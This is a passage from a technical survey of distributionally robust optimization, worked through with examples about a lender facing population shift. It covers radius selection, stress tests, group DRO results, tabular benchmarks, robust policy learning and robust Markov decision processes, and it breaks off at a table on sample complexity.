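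Some recent methods let the radius or shape of the set depend on what is known about the shift. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) trains a model to predict a high quantile of the next forecast error from current conditions and uses the prediction as the radius, so the set can grow in volatile periods. But each error measures the distance between a forecast and a single outcome, not between two populations. *Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts* (2025) instead uses estimates of how likely each feature is to shift, and penalises changes in stable features more heavily than changes in unstable ones. The method performed well in numerical tests even when these estimates were imprecise.

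Past data can also test the cap itself. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) selects the radius by how often the worst-case risk is at least as high as the average loss in a batch of cases. It retrains the decision at each candidate radius, because a larger radius does not always make the cap hold more often. A lender could use past years as the batches and check the cap on its average loss directly, without estimating a distance between distributions. However, a cap that held for every past batch may still fail in a new population.

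A small sample from the new population is more direct evidence. Duchi and Namkoong suggest tuning the radius on a small dataset from a subgroup with worse than average results. In their simulations, this worked well even for rare subgroups far from the one sampled. If the lender can re-measure only a few features, *The s-value* (2021) offers a way to find the most sensitive ones, by measuring how small a shift in each variable would change a statistical conclusion.

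When there is no such sample, Duchi and Namkoong propose sorting the training data by outcome, dividing them into five equal groups and choosing the radius that gives the lowest loss on the worst group. This suits a continuous outcome better than loan default. With a 20% default rate, the top group would consist entirely of defaulters, and the procedure would favour forecasts near 0.5 for everyone, the same uninformative result that conditional value at risk gave earlier. A lender would do better to split the records by year or region. Duchi and Namkoong regard how to choose the radius as an open question, and say that the formal guarantee covers only shifts inside the chosen ball.

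### Stress tests

A stress test avoids choosing a radius in advance. The lender decides how much loss it can tolerate and calculates the smallest shift that would exceed it. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, do this with KL divergence. For a threshold y, the smallest shift is

max over λ ≥ 0: λy − ln(average of e^(λℓᵢ))

The worst-case problem can also be inverted by fixing a loss and finding the smallest divergence at which the policy's average loss reaches it. Suppose the population is 80% easy cases and 20% hard ones, and the policy has a loss of 0.1 on easy cases and 0.5 on hard ones. Its average loss reaches 0.34 when hard cases rise to 60% of the population, a KL divergence of 0.38. A second policy with losses of 0.2 and 0.4 has a higher average loss today, 0.24 instead of 0.18, but reaches 0.34 only when hard cases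 make up 70%, a divergence of 0.58. A lender that cannot tolerate an average loss above 0.34 might prefer the second policy.

Namkoong and colleagues report a real case in which average performance was a poor guide to later accuracy. They trained two standard classifiers on 2015 data to predict whether people use healthcare. The two did almost equally well on other 2015 data, but their accuracy diverged sharply in later years. Across their tests, the designs ranked highest by their stability measure kept performing well.

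Someone still has to judge whether a shift of 0.38 is likely. This is easier than choosing a radius without any guide, because the test also describes the population that would cause the failure, so a loan officer can consider whether hard cases might triple. The estimate becomes less reliable as the tolerated loss rises, because it depends on increasingly rare cases.

The smallest harmful shift may also be implausible, such as an influx of people chosen because they will default. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) reduces this problem by having the user specify which variables may shift and which must stay fixed. The method then finds the worst subpopulation of a given size within those limits. For instance, the lender could let employment vary while holding the age distribution fixed.

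Li and colleagues also study robust satisficing, a training method that fixes a tolerable reference loss and finds the policy whose risk rises above it most slowly as the population moves away. In their analysis, DRO is better when the size of the shift is known but its direction is not, while robust satisficing can be better when the direction is known and the size has been badly underestimated.

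### Applicants of a new kind

Suppose the lender has only ever lent to people with a credit file and now starts accepting applicants without one. No KL or chi-square ball around its records includes the new population, whatever the radius, so the coverage argument no longer applies. The cap may still hold by luck. Suppose the 80/20 policy, which has an average loss of 0.18 on the existing population, has a loss of 0.9 on the new applicants. If they make up 5% of all applicants, the risk rises to about 0.22, which is below the cap of 0.26 for a chi-square radius of 0.25. If they make up half, the risk is 0.54, which is higher than the worst-case risk over any divergence ball, since that cannot exceed 0.5.

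A Wasserstein ball can include the new applicants, but the designer must first decide how far they are from existing ones. Suppose the new applicants have no credit file, and this counts as three units of distance from everyone in the data. If the distance ignored outcomes, a population with 5% new applicants would be 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 from the original.

The distance must also account for changes in outcome. Le and Malick describe a distance that adds a fixed amount κ whenever the outcome changes. If existing applicants default at 20% and the new ones at 60%, then 2% of the whole population must change from repaying to defaulting, and the total distance is 0.15 + 0.02κ. The radius must therefore be at least 0.17 if κ = 1 and 0.35 if κ = 10. If the designer forbids changes of outcome, no radius covers the new population.

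*Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (2024) describes a stress test that alters cases as well as reweighting them, so it can also cover applicants unlike those on record. But it too requires a choice of how heavily to penalise one kind of change relative to the other. The lender's records cannot show whether three units is the right distance for a missing file or what κ should be, because they contain nobody without a file. The lender could estimate such applicants' default rate to within about five percentage points by making 400 loans to them and waiting for the outcomes.

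## What robustness costs and how it has performed on recorded shifts

Widening the ambiguity set makes it more likely to cover the next shift, but it also has a downside for the lender. This downside was small in the earlier example of a single forecast for everyone. In practice it can be much larger, and it does not always show up in the average loss.

### Four costs

DRO raises the average loss because it moves weight from common cases to hard ones, and a model of limited flexibility cannot fit both equally well. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, trained linear classifiers on census data to predict who has a high income. The ordinary classifier misclassified 15.3% of test cases, compared with 18.7% for a version of DRO that guarded against changes in the share of high earners. The worst-case error over such changes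 was 30.4% for the ordinary classifier and 19.1% for the DRO version.

The lender also does worse when it guards against shifts that never happen. Li and colleagues simulated a shop that stocks two products and loses more when it runs out of the second. The DRO policy ordered extra stock of the second product, which helps if demand for that product rises. When demand rose mainly for the first product and the radius was too large, DRO did worse than ordinary training. In another simulation, ten stores could order stock in advance or pay 30 a unit for emergency orders. When advance stock cost 5 a unit and the shift was overestimated, the DRO policy ordered so much that its total cost was well above that of ordinary training. The disadvantage shrank as advance stock became more expensive, because the DRO policy then ordered less of it.

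Mislabelled and noisy cases are a third problem for robust training, because their losses are high and the opponent gives them extra weight. Suppose a share e of the records has one high loss and the rest share one low loss. In a chi-square ball of radius ρ, the high-loss share can grow to e + √(ρe(1 − e)). If 1% of the lender's records carry the wrong outcome and ρ is 4, those records make up 21% of the worst-case population. Conditional value at risk with α = 0.2 limits them to 5%, because it caps every weight at 5.

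Finally, DRO needs more computation and data. Most of the extra computation goes into tuning, and a single run can take little longer than usual. In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) fine-tuned a large pretrained model for tabular data. Updating the whole model took 247 seconds with DRO and 214 with ordinary training. Hu and colleagues guarantee that the parameters of their linear version of DRO approach the ideal ones at a rate of N^(−1/4) for N records. At that rate, halving the error takes 16 times as many records instead of the usual four. They note that a guarantee for one specific divergence might recover the usual rate. In reinforcement learning, where a policy chooses a series of actions, robustness also requires more samples.

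### When DRO returns the ordinary classifier

A lender can accept these drawbacks and still get the same classifier as ordinary training would produce. Hu and colleagues proved this for classification with divergence balls, under certain assumptions. They measure performance after deployment by the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one.

With this loss, the opponent can only move weight from right decisions to wrong ones, so the worst-case error depends only on the overall error rate e. For a chi-square ball, the worst-case error is e + √(ρe(1 − e)), the same formula as for the mislabelled records, until it reaches 1 at e = 1/(1 + ρ). Up to that point it rises with e, so the classifier with the lowest ordinary error also has the lowest worst-case error.

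Suppose, for example, that renters make up a fifth of applicants. Policy A gets 10% of all decisions wrong, and all of its errors are on renters, so it is wrong for half of the renters. Policy B has a 12% error rate for both renters and owners. With ρ = 1, the worst-case error is 40% for A and 44% for B, so DRO selects A, as ordinary training does. But if renters grew to 60% of applicants, A would get 30% of decisions wrong, while B would still get 12% wrong.

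In training, lenders rarely minimise the 0-1 loss itself, because it is hard to optimise. They minimise a smoother substitute such as the logistic loss. Hu and colleagues have two further theorems for this case:

- Suppose the designer knows the true training distribution and can choose any function of the features. For a broad family of losses, including the logistic and hinge losses, and a divergence built from a differentiable function, DRO has a solution that makes the same decisions as the most accurate classifier for the training population.
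- With finite data and a restricted model that outputs one score, every point where DRO training can settle is also a point where ordinary training could settle with a steeper loss. A steeper loss penalises badly misclassified cases more heavily. For linear models with convex losses, the two methods share a global optimum.

The second theorem is weaker than the first, because ordinary training with a steeper loss can produce a different decision boundary from training with the original loss. DRO can therefore still change some decisions. But the theorem gives no reason to expect the new decisions to perform better after a shift, and a steeper loss makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers.

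Despite both results, DRO may still be useful to a lender that uses the forecast itself. Forecasts of 0.2 and 0.3 lead to different prices if the forecast sets the interest rate, even though both lead to approval when the lender accepts anyone with a default probability below 0.5. The 0-1 loss also weights both kinds of error equally, whereas a default usually costs a lender more than a lost customer. With unequal costs, the rankings by average and worst-case loss can differ.

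Hu and colleagues attribute the problem partly to letting the opponent reweight each case separately. They instead sort the data into categories and let the opponent change only each category's share. For a chi-square ball of moderate radius ρ, the worst-case risk then equals the ordinary risk plus √ρ times the standard deviation of the risk across categories. With renters and owners as the categories and ρ = 1, policy A has a worst-case error of 10% + 20% = 30%. Policy B has an error of 12% in both categories, so its worst case is also 12%, and DRO now chooses B.

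They tested the remedy on eight datasets, with a KL radius of 0.5 and shifts in the shares of the outcome classes. Unstructured DRO had a higher ordinary error than ordinary training on all eight. The structured version had a lower worst-case error than ordinary training on seven. On the eighth, a set of satellite images, the worst-case error stayed at about 40% while the ordinary error rose from 25% to 32%. These tests used the right categories and measured the worst case over the same set of shifts as training. They confirm that the method solves the problem it was designed for, but none of them used a recorded shift.

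### Telling errors from neglected groups

In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) tested whether outliers explain DRO's poor results. They used COMPAS, a dataset of American defendants, to predict who would reoffend within two years. With 5,049 training records, conditional value at risk and chi-square DRO were both less accurate than ordinary training, even on the worst-served of four groups defined by race and sex. Both methods' accuracy also fluctuated during training.

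Zhai and colleagues then removed the 1,000 records that an ordinary model fitted worst, in five rounds of 200. Both forms of DRO became accurate and stable. This alone is weak evidence, because removing the hardest fifth of the data also removes genuine hard cases and makes the task easier. Stronger evidence came from flipping 20% of the labels in the cleaned data, which barely affected ordinary training but made both forms of DRO much worse.

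DORO, the method they proposed, sorts each training batch by loss, sets aside the fraction ε of examples with the highest losses and applies DRO to the rest. They compared it with ordinary training and plain DRO on COMPAS and two larger datasets, CelebA and CivilComments. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the task is to recognise blond hair. CivilComments contains online comments, some of them toxic, and is part of WILDS, a benchmark of shifts that occur in real use.

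| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Ordinary training | Conditional value at risk | The same with DORO | Chi-square DRO | The same with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 | 67.3 | 69.2 |
| CelebA | 53.9 | 66.4 | 72.2 | 67.8 | 68.3 |
| CivilComments | 64.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 | 65.6 | 67.2 |

Plain DRO clearly beat ordinary training on only one of the three datasets, and there it reduced average accuracy from 95% to about 83%. DORO improved worst-group accuracy on all three, although on COMPAS it was less than half a percentage point ahead of ordinary training.

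None of these methods used group labels during training, but Zhai and colleagues used group labels in the validation data to choose the final model and its settings. When they tried to choose without them, none of their strategies worked well. A lender that turns to DRO because it has no group labels would face the same difficulty.

The settings that worked best also offered no guarantee for the smallest group. That group makes up about 0.8% of CelebA, so covering it would require α = 0.008. DORO worked best at α = 0.25, and plain DRO also did best with an α far above 0.008. By the earlier argument, protecting the smallest group in this experiment would have required a set too large to train on well.

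Filtering has a similar problem, because the high losses that DRO is meant to reduce for a genuine minority can also cause the filter to drop that minority. In CelebA, a filter that drops 1% of cases could in principle remove the whole smallest group. The best results came from dropping 0.5%. Zhai and colleagues prove an upper bound on the worst group's risk, but it is loose. With α = 0.2, a root-mean-square loss of up to 0.3 and a 1% filter, the bound is at least 0.45.

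Later work has mostly tried to give the filter stronger theoretical support. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) points out that DORO's training algorithm has no guarantee of convergence and can fail even at estimating a mean from contaminated data. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) adds a similar filter to a smoother, Bayesian form of DRO and analyses its convergence. But better algorithms cannot distinguish a mislabelled case from a neglected one from its loss alone. A lender could have staff check a sample of its highest-loss files to see which kind is more common.

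### Group DRO on images and text

Group labels remove much of this ambiguity, because a few mislabelled records barely change a large group's average loss. The best-known results for group DRO come from Sagawa and colleagues (2020), who tested it on CelebA and Waterbirds. In Waterbirds, the background usually matches the type of bird, so a model can learn to recognise water instead of waterbirds. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists results for these and two text datasets, CivilComments and MultiNLI. In MultiNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

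| Dataset | Ordinary training: worst group (mean), % | Group reweighting: worst group, % | Group DRO: worst group (mean), % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 (98.1) | 87.6 | 91.4 (93.5) |
| CelebA | 46.9 (95.3) | 84.3 | 88.9 (92.9) |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 (82.8) | 69.6 | 77.7 (81.4) |
| CivilComments | 55.6 (92.1) | 72.0 | 70.0 (89.9) |

Compared with ordinary training, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 12 to 42 percentage points and lowered mean accuracy by 1 to 5. However, it used group labels for training and validation, while ordinary training used none, so the differences in the table reflect both the new objective and the extra information.

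Group reweighting is a fairer comparison because it had the same labels. It gives each group equal total weight before training as usual, so it guards against one particular mix of groups and involves no opponent. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, concluded that balancing groups or classes matched the best methods of the time, trained faster and needed no extra settings. They also found that group labels matter much more for choosing among models than for training them. In the table above, reweighting recovers most of the gain from group DRO on Waterbirds and CelebA, outperforms group DRO on CivilComments and falls well behind it on MultiNLI.

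Results for ordinary training, the baseline, also vary a great deal. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) reports two versions of ordinary training. The stronger one raised worst-group accuracy from 57.6% to 66.5% on CelebA and from 41.7% to 75.6% on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. Published CelebA figures for ordinary training, including the 46.9% above, therefore differ by almost 20 points. Group DRO's 88.9% still exceeds all of them, but a smaller reported gain could easily disappear with a better baseline.

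New papers do not always rerun the older methods. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) takes all its group DRO figures from earlier papers. If training practice has improved since then, such a comparison may favour the new method.

Performance also depends on how the groups are chosen. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) applied group DRO and resampling to four datasets with many groupings. Some groupings improved performance on the worst group, while others made it worse than the baseline. A lender using the same records and algorithm might get better results by splitting on employment but worse results by splitting on region.

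Group DRO also assumes that the distribution within each group does not change. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the make-up of the minority groups in Waterbirds, CelebA and a set of coloured digits. On Waterbirds, where the change was moderate, most existing methods lost a good deal of worst-group accuracy. The paper's method, which also guards against changes within each group, had the highest worst-group accuracy on all three datasets. Its settings were chosen using validation data with group labels, and the shifts were artificial.

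### Recorded shifts in tabular data

DRO has a weaker record on tabular data, which is what lenders mostly use. Liu and colleagues compared 22 methods, five of them forms of DRO, on seven shifts in census and traffic data. Six of the shifts were natural, such as the change in population when an income model trained in California is used in Puerto Rico. They constructed the seventh by changing the mix of younger and older people.

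DRO was competitive on three of the seven shifts: from Mississippi to Hawaii when predicting who had changed address, from New York to Bogotá when predicting the length of taxi rides, and the constructed age shift. It did poorly on the others, and its results depended heavily on its settings. Tree ensembles such as XGBoost, which combine many small decision trees, did well on six of the seven. But they lost about as much accuracy as other models when the population changed, so their advantage probably came from a better fit to the original data. Balancing methods built on XGBoost did not clearly improve on it.

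The comparison with trees may be somewhat unfair to DRO. Liu and colleagues used neural networks for all the DRO methods, so part of the gap may come from the network. They also allowed every method 200 configurations, which for a DRO method had to cover its own settings as well as the network's.

By default, Liu and colleagues tuned all methods on data from the original population. For the move from California to Puerto Rico, they also tried tuning on data from Puerto Rico, which improved DRO notably but improved tree ensembles too. Tuning on the new population also undermines the case for DRO as a method that needs no knowledge of the direction of the shift. A lender that has labelled cases from that population can also train on them. In the same example, adding 250 cases from the kind of worker whose income had become hardest to predict helped more than adding 250 random ones.

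The original model lost 10.3 points of accuracy between California and Puerto Rico, mostly because it lacked one feature. When Liu and colleagues added each person's English proficiency, the loss fell to 2.1 points. Adding it made no significant difference in South Dakota. Choosing this remedy required knowing why Puerto Rico's population differed, and a radius specifies only how large a shift to guard against.

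*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) included five DRO methods in its comparison and described robust methods as ineffective against real shifts in tabular data.

The ordinary baseline has since changed with the arrival of tabular foundation models, which are networks already trained on a very large number of tables. Given a new table of labelled cases, such a model predicts further cases without retraining. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them on three datasets from TableShift, a benchmark introduced in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023). One dataset covers the repayment of home equity loans. Performance generally fell after the shift, by up to 0.06 in AUC, and models that did better before the shift tended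 to do better after it. The study included no DRO method, but it suggests that pretraining alone does not solve the problem.

Kim and colleagues combined such a model, TabPFN-3, with group DRO. They had no true group labels, so they clustered the model's internal representations of the training cases, separately for each outcome, and used the clusters as groups. They trained only 8,320 parameters, about 0.016% of the model, which control how much attention weight the model gives each labelled example when it predicts a new case. They chose the settings without true group labels.

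| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Five benchmarks | Income, within three states | Income, from one state to another |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 46.0 | 66.1 | 64.3 |
| TabPFN-3 with ordinary fine-tuning | 48.0 | 67.5 | 64.3 |
| TabPFN-3 with group DRO | 72.6 | 71.1 | 68.3 |

This is the best recent evidence for DRO on tabular data, because the method beat a tuned version of the same model and a strong tree ensemble without using group labels. When Kim and colleagues trained the same 8,320 parameters with the ordinary objective, worst-group accuracy on the five benchmarks was 47.3%. The gain therefore comes from the DRO objective and the estimated groups, not from the choice of which parameters to train.

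But the 25-point gain on the benchmarks probably overstates the benefit to a lender. Each group combines a personal characteristic with an outcome, so one group might be women who defaulted. If few people default, a classifier that predicts default only when the estimated probability is above 50% will miss most defaulters and score badly on such groups. On the credit default dataset, accuracy on the worst group rose from 32% with ordinary fine-tuning to 60% with group DRO. A lower cut-off might have achieved some of this gain without retraining. The average that Kim and colleagues report counts every group equally, so it does not measure how much accuracy the policy lost over the whole population.

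The gain was smaller, at about 4 points, when the model was applied in a different state, and it was uneven. Worst-group accuracy rose from 60% to 70% within Arizona but fell from 77% to 71% within Massachusetts. It also fell when a model trained in Massachusetts was applied in Michigan. The ordinary model's worst-group accuracy was already highest in Massachusetts, so group DRO may have had little to correct there while still having its drawbacks.

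### Two defences of DRO

Defenders of DRO can reply that average accuracy is the wrong test for a method designed to improve the worst case. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) describes the worry that a strong average can hide poor results for minorities. On CelebA, for example, an ordinary model can be right on 95% of all photographs but on fewer than half of those in the worst group.

This defence holds for group DRO on images, where the worst group gained far more than the average lost. It fails for generic balls on COMPAS, where they did worse than ordinary training even on the worst group. It does not fully answer the tabular results either, because Liu and colleagues measured average loss on the new population, which is the loss a lender bears once its population has changed. A single shift can still be an unfair test, because DRO may have guarded against a different one. It would be fairer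 to train one policy, apply it to many recorded shifts and compare the highest losses. This could also show how often the loss stayed below the computed cap, which accuracy figures alone do not show.

The other reply, which has stronger evidence, is that generic balls represent DRO poorly and better-shaped sets perform better. Hu and colleagues avoided their own equivalence result by adding structure to the set, and the largest gains on image and tabular data came from sets built on groups. But the set must have the right shape, as the experiments with different groupings show, and group mixtures leave out concept shift within a group. Liu and colleagues found 169 pairs of populations between which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. In 87% of these pairs, concept shift accounted for more than half of the fall.

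A second method that Kim and colleagues tested partly covers such changes. It makes separate predictions from different subsets of the training data and lets the opponent mix them, so the relation between features and outcome can vary within the range seen in those subsets. On shifts between states, its worst-group accuracy was 71.9%, compared with 68.3% for group DRO and 64.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. This result on a recorded shift is promising, but it rests on three moves between three states. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) notes that relatively few studies have rigorously tested established methods for tables under controlled shifts.

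## Robust policies that choose actions

A lender that sets interest rates has records of how each applicant behaved at the rate they received, but not of how they would have behaved at another rate. It therefore cannot check its choices as easily as a lender that only forecasts default, which can eventually compare every forecast with what the borrower did. Before the lender can protect a new pricing policy against a change in the population, it has to estimate how that policy would have performed in the old population.

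### Learning from another policy's records

Off-policy evaluation estimates the average reward of a new policy from data that an old policy collected. The standard method is importance weighting. Each record in which the new policy would have taken the recorded action a gets a weight of 1/π₀(a|x), where π₀(a|x) is the probability that the old policy took action a for an applicant with features x. All other records get a weight of zero.

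Suppose the lender has 1,000 records, half from salaried applicants and half from the self-employed. It offered everyone either a low or a high rate at random, with a 20% chance of the high rate for salaried applicants and 80% for the self-employed. At the high rate, 90% of salaried borrowers and 60% of self-employed borrowers repaid. Of the 500 people who received the high rate, 330 repaid, or 66%. But this understates how many would repay if everyone received it, because four-fifths of the 500 were self-employed. Importance weighting counts each salaried record 5 times and each self-employed record 1.25 times:

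(5 × 90 + 1.25 × 240) / 1,000 = 0.75

This is the correct repayment rate for a population split evenly between the two groups.

The method needs two conditions. *Distributional Robust Batch Contextual Bandits* (Blanchet, Si and colleagues, 2020) also assumes them. First, the records must include everything that influenced both the action and the outcome. A loan officer's unrecorded hunch could violate this condition. Second, the old policy must have given every action some minimum probability for every applicant. A lender that sets rates by a fixed formula violates this condition. Very small probabilities are also a problem because they make the estimate depend heavily on a few records. If only 1% of salaried applicants had received the high rate, five records would determine half of the estimate.

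### Adding a worst case

Blanchet and colleagues let the opponent choose any population within a KL ball around the old one. A population here includes each applicant's features and the reward that every possible action would bring. The designer then solves

max over policies π, min over Q with KL(Q, P) ≤ ρ: E_Q[r(π(x))]

where r(π(x)) is the reward from the action that π picks for an applicant with features x. The duality argument for KL balls again replaces the opponent's choice with a single number:

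worst-case reward = max over λ > 0: −λρ − λ ln(weighted average of e^(−r/λ))

The average uses importance weights divided by their sum. Without this normalisation, the estimate can become infinite. As λ grows, every e^(−r/λ) approaches 1, so the unnormalised average approaches the average weight. If the average weight is below e^(−ρ), the expression grows without limit. Kallus, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *Doubly Robust Distributionally Robust Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, show that unnormalised weights fail in the robust problem even though they work in ordinary off-policy evaluation.

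Considering the worst case can change the lender's choice. Suppose a high-rate loan earns $20 if the borrower repays and loses $50 otherwise. If 75% repay, the average profit is $2.50. A low-rate loan earns $8 if the borrower repays and loses $50 otherwise, and 90% repay, so the average profit is $2.20. Ordinary policy learning picks the high rate. A KL ball of radius 0.054 lets the default rate rise from 25% to 40% at the high rate and from 10% to 21% at the low rate. The worst-case profits are then −$8 and about −$4, so the robust policy picks the low rate. If the lender could also refuse applicants, which always yields zero profit, the robust policy would lend to nobody.

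Blanchet and colleagues measure a learned policy by its regret, the gap between its worst-case reward and that of the best policy in the chosen class. They prove that regret shrinks as 1/√n for n records and that no method can improve on this rate in general. The bound does not grow with ρ, but it is inversely proportional to the smallest probability that the old policy gave any action. It also assumes that the designer finds the best policy on the records, whereas their algorithm, which alternates between updating the policy and λ, guarantees only a local optimum.

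Blanchet and colleagues tested the method on 180,002 Michigan voters from an experiment before the August 2006 primary election. Each household had received either nothing or one of four letters, chosen at random. The most forceful letter warned that the neighbours would learn who had voted. The reward was 1 for voting and 0 for not voting, minus a penalty that rose from 0.30 for no letter to 0.38 for the most forceful one. They trained small decision trees on 100 of the 101 cities and tested them on the remaining one, repeating this for every city.

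| Policy | Standard deviation across cities | 5th percentile of reward | 10th percentile of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.099 | −0.110 | −0.069 |
| Robust, ρ = 0.1 | 0.099 | −0.101 | −0.049 |
| Robust, ρ = 0.2 | 0.090 | −0.079 | −0.052 |
| Robust, ρ = 0.3 | 0.086 | −0.068 | −0.041 |
| Robust, ρ = 0.4 | 0.086 | −0.068 | −0.043 |

Robust training improved results in the worst cities, and Blanchet and colleagues describe the average rewards as comparable. Testing on 101 held-out cities is also fairer to DRO than testing on a single shift. But, much like the lender that refuses everyone, the policy trained at ρ = 0.4 sends no letter to most voters.

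Part of the gain at the 5th percentile may also come from less noisy measurement. The test counts each voter who received no letter 1.8 times and each voter who received a given letter 9 times, because those are the inverses of the probabilities of assignment. Scores are therefore less noisy for a policy that rarely sends letters, and in a small city noise alone can produce a very low score.

### Unknown probabilities and shifts in outcomes alone

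In the voting experiment the probabilities were known, but a lender whose staff set rates by judgement would have to estimate them. Kallus and colleagues therefore adapt the doubly robust method, which combines a model of the old policy's choices with a model of the outcomes. The main error from these two models is the product of their separate errors. If each error shrinks faster than N^(−1/4), where N is the number of records, the regret can still shrink as N^(−1/2).

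This is harder in the robust problem because the outcome model has to predict e^(−r/λ), and the best λ varies from policy to policy. To evaluate a single policy, Kallus and colleagues fit the model at an initial estimate of λ. To search over policies, they use a random forest that gives predictions for every λ.

In simulations by Kallus and colleagues, doubly robust learning raised the worst-case reward by about 1% at a radius of 0.1 and by less at larger radii. Its running time grows with the square of the number of records, while that of simple weighting grows linearly. They conclude that simple weighting remains attractive for learning a policy in many practical situations. For evaluating a fixed policy, the doubly robust method had a clearer advantage once the sample was large enough.

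Both methods allow features and outcomes to shift together. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts*, consider this unnecessarily cautious when the designer can observe the new features. A lender, for example, immediately sees who is applying and can reweight its records to match, but it learns about defaults much later. Wang and colleagues therefore keep the distribution of features fixed and let the opponent change only the distribution of outcomes, separately for each feature value x and within a KL radius of ρ.

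The KL divergence between two joint distributions is the divergence between their feature distributions plus the average divergence between their outcome distributions given the features. Every population in the new set therefore also lies in the joint ball of the same radius, so the worst case over the new set is no more severe than over the ball. The regret still shrinks as 1/√n. The new set fits the evidence from Liu and colleagues that concept shift is the most common kind of shift in tabular data.

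In a simulation with 19,500 records and a radius of 0.1, the new method achieved a worst-case reward of 0.168, compared with 0.062 for an adapted version of Blanchet and colleagues' algorithm. This comparison favours the new method because the worst case is measured over the set that the new method trained against. Wang and colleagues also perturbed the outcomes at random, at the same KL distance, and took the lowest average reward over 100 test sets. On this measure, the gap was much smaller, with 0.217 for the new method and 0.202 for the adapted algorithm.

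### Robust Markov decision processes

A lender that manages credit limits acts on the same customer many times, and each decision affects what happens next. A Markov decision process describes this with a set of states, such as "up to date" and "late", and a set of actions, such as raising or keeping a limit. An action a in state s brings a reward r(s, a) and moves the customer to state s′ with probability P(s′|s, a). A discount factor γ, below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The best achievable value V(s) from each state satisfies the Bellman equation:

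V(s) = max over a: r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a)V(s′)

Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, warn that the best policy can be very sensitive to errors in the transition probabilities. A robust Markov decision process replaces each set of probabilities with an ambiguity set U(s, a). Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, proved that under a condition explained below, the best worst-case value satisfies a robust Bellman equation:

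V(s) = max over a, min over p in U(s, a): r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′)V(s′)

Suppose a customer with a high limit brings in $10 a year and has a 90% chance of staying for another year. With γ = 0.9, the customer is worth 10/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or about $53. A customer with a low limit brings in $7 a year and has a 95% chance of staying, for a value of about $48. The lender has less experience with high limits, so its worst case lowers the chance of staying to 80% for a high limit and 93% for a low one. The values drop to $36 and $43, and the robust policy chooses the low limit. The high-limit value falls by about a third because the lower probability applies every year.

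The lender can solve the robust equation by starting with any guess for V and repeatedly substituting the latest estimate into the right-hand side. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. The inner minimum is a DRO problem over the next state, so duality makes it quick to solve for common uncertainty sets. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003), in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, concluded that robustness adds practically no computation. But in Iyengar's early tests, robust value iteration took about twice as long as the ordinary version with 500 states and nearly five times as long with 2,000.

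Iyengar also compared robust and ordinary policies on randomly generated problems of deciding when to stop a process, using confidence regions around the estimated probabilities as the ambiguity sets. At 95% confidence, the robust policy earned about 15% less than the ordinary policy if the estimates were right, but its worst-case reward was more than 2.5 times as large. These sets guard against estimation error but not against a change such as a recession.

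### Rectangularity and excess caution

The robust Bellman equation relies on rectangularity, which lets the opponent choose the transition probabilities in each state independently of its choices in other states. Iyengar uses a stronger version, in which the opponent also chooses separately for each action. Grand-Clément (2026) explains in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that under rectangularity the opponent's problem is also an ordinary decision process, which is why the usual algorithms work. Without rectangularity, finding the best robust policy is strongly NP-hard in general, as *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes.

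Rectangularity can make a policy too cautious when the same cause affects several states. Suppose a borrower has a variable-rate loan this year and will live off savings next year. High market interest rates mean a 30% risk of default this year and 10% next year, while low rates mean 10% and then 30%. If market rates stay the same for both years, the chance of getting through both is 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% either way. A rectangular uncertainty set also allows high rates this year and low rates next year, which reduces the chance to 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%. The lender would then plan for this case even if it knew that rates would not change.

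Iyengar gives a similar example with a ball from an urn of unknown composition. Rectangularity treats two stages of information about one ball as if they came from independent urns. It also allows the probabilities to change each time the process returns to a state. He considers this reasonable for a road network, where traffic may have changed before a driver returns to the same junction, but less so for a data network, where a message can return almost at once. He shows that the problem of changing probabilities disappears if the designer considers only policies that always treat a given state in the same way.

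### How many samples robustness needs

Robust policies can be easier or harder to learn than ordinary ones, depending on the shape of the ambiguity set. *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2023) assumes the designer has a simulator that can generate transitions from any state and action. It compares chi-square divergence with total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. For example, if the default rate rises from 20% to 30%, the total variation distance is 0.1.

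For S states, A actions and a permitted error e in the value, the required numbers of samples are as follows, leaving out constants and logarithms:

| Objective | Samples needed | Relative to ordinary learning at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
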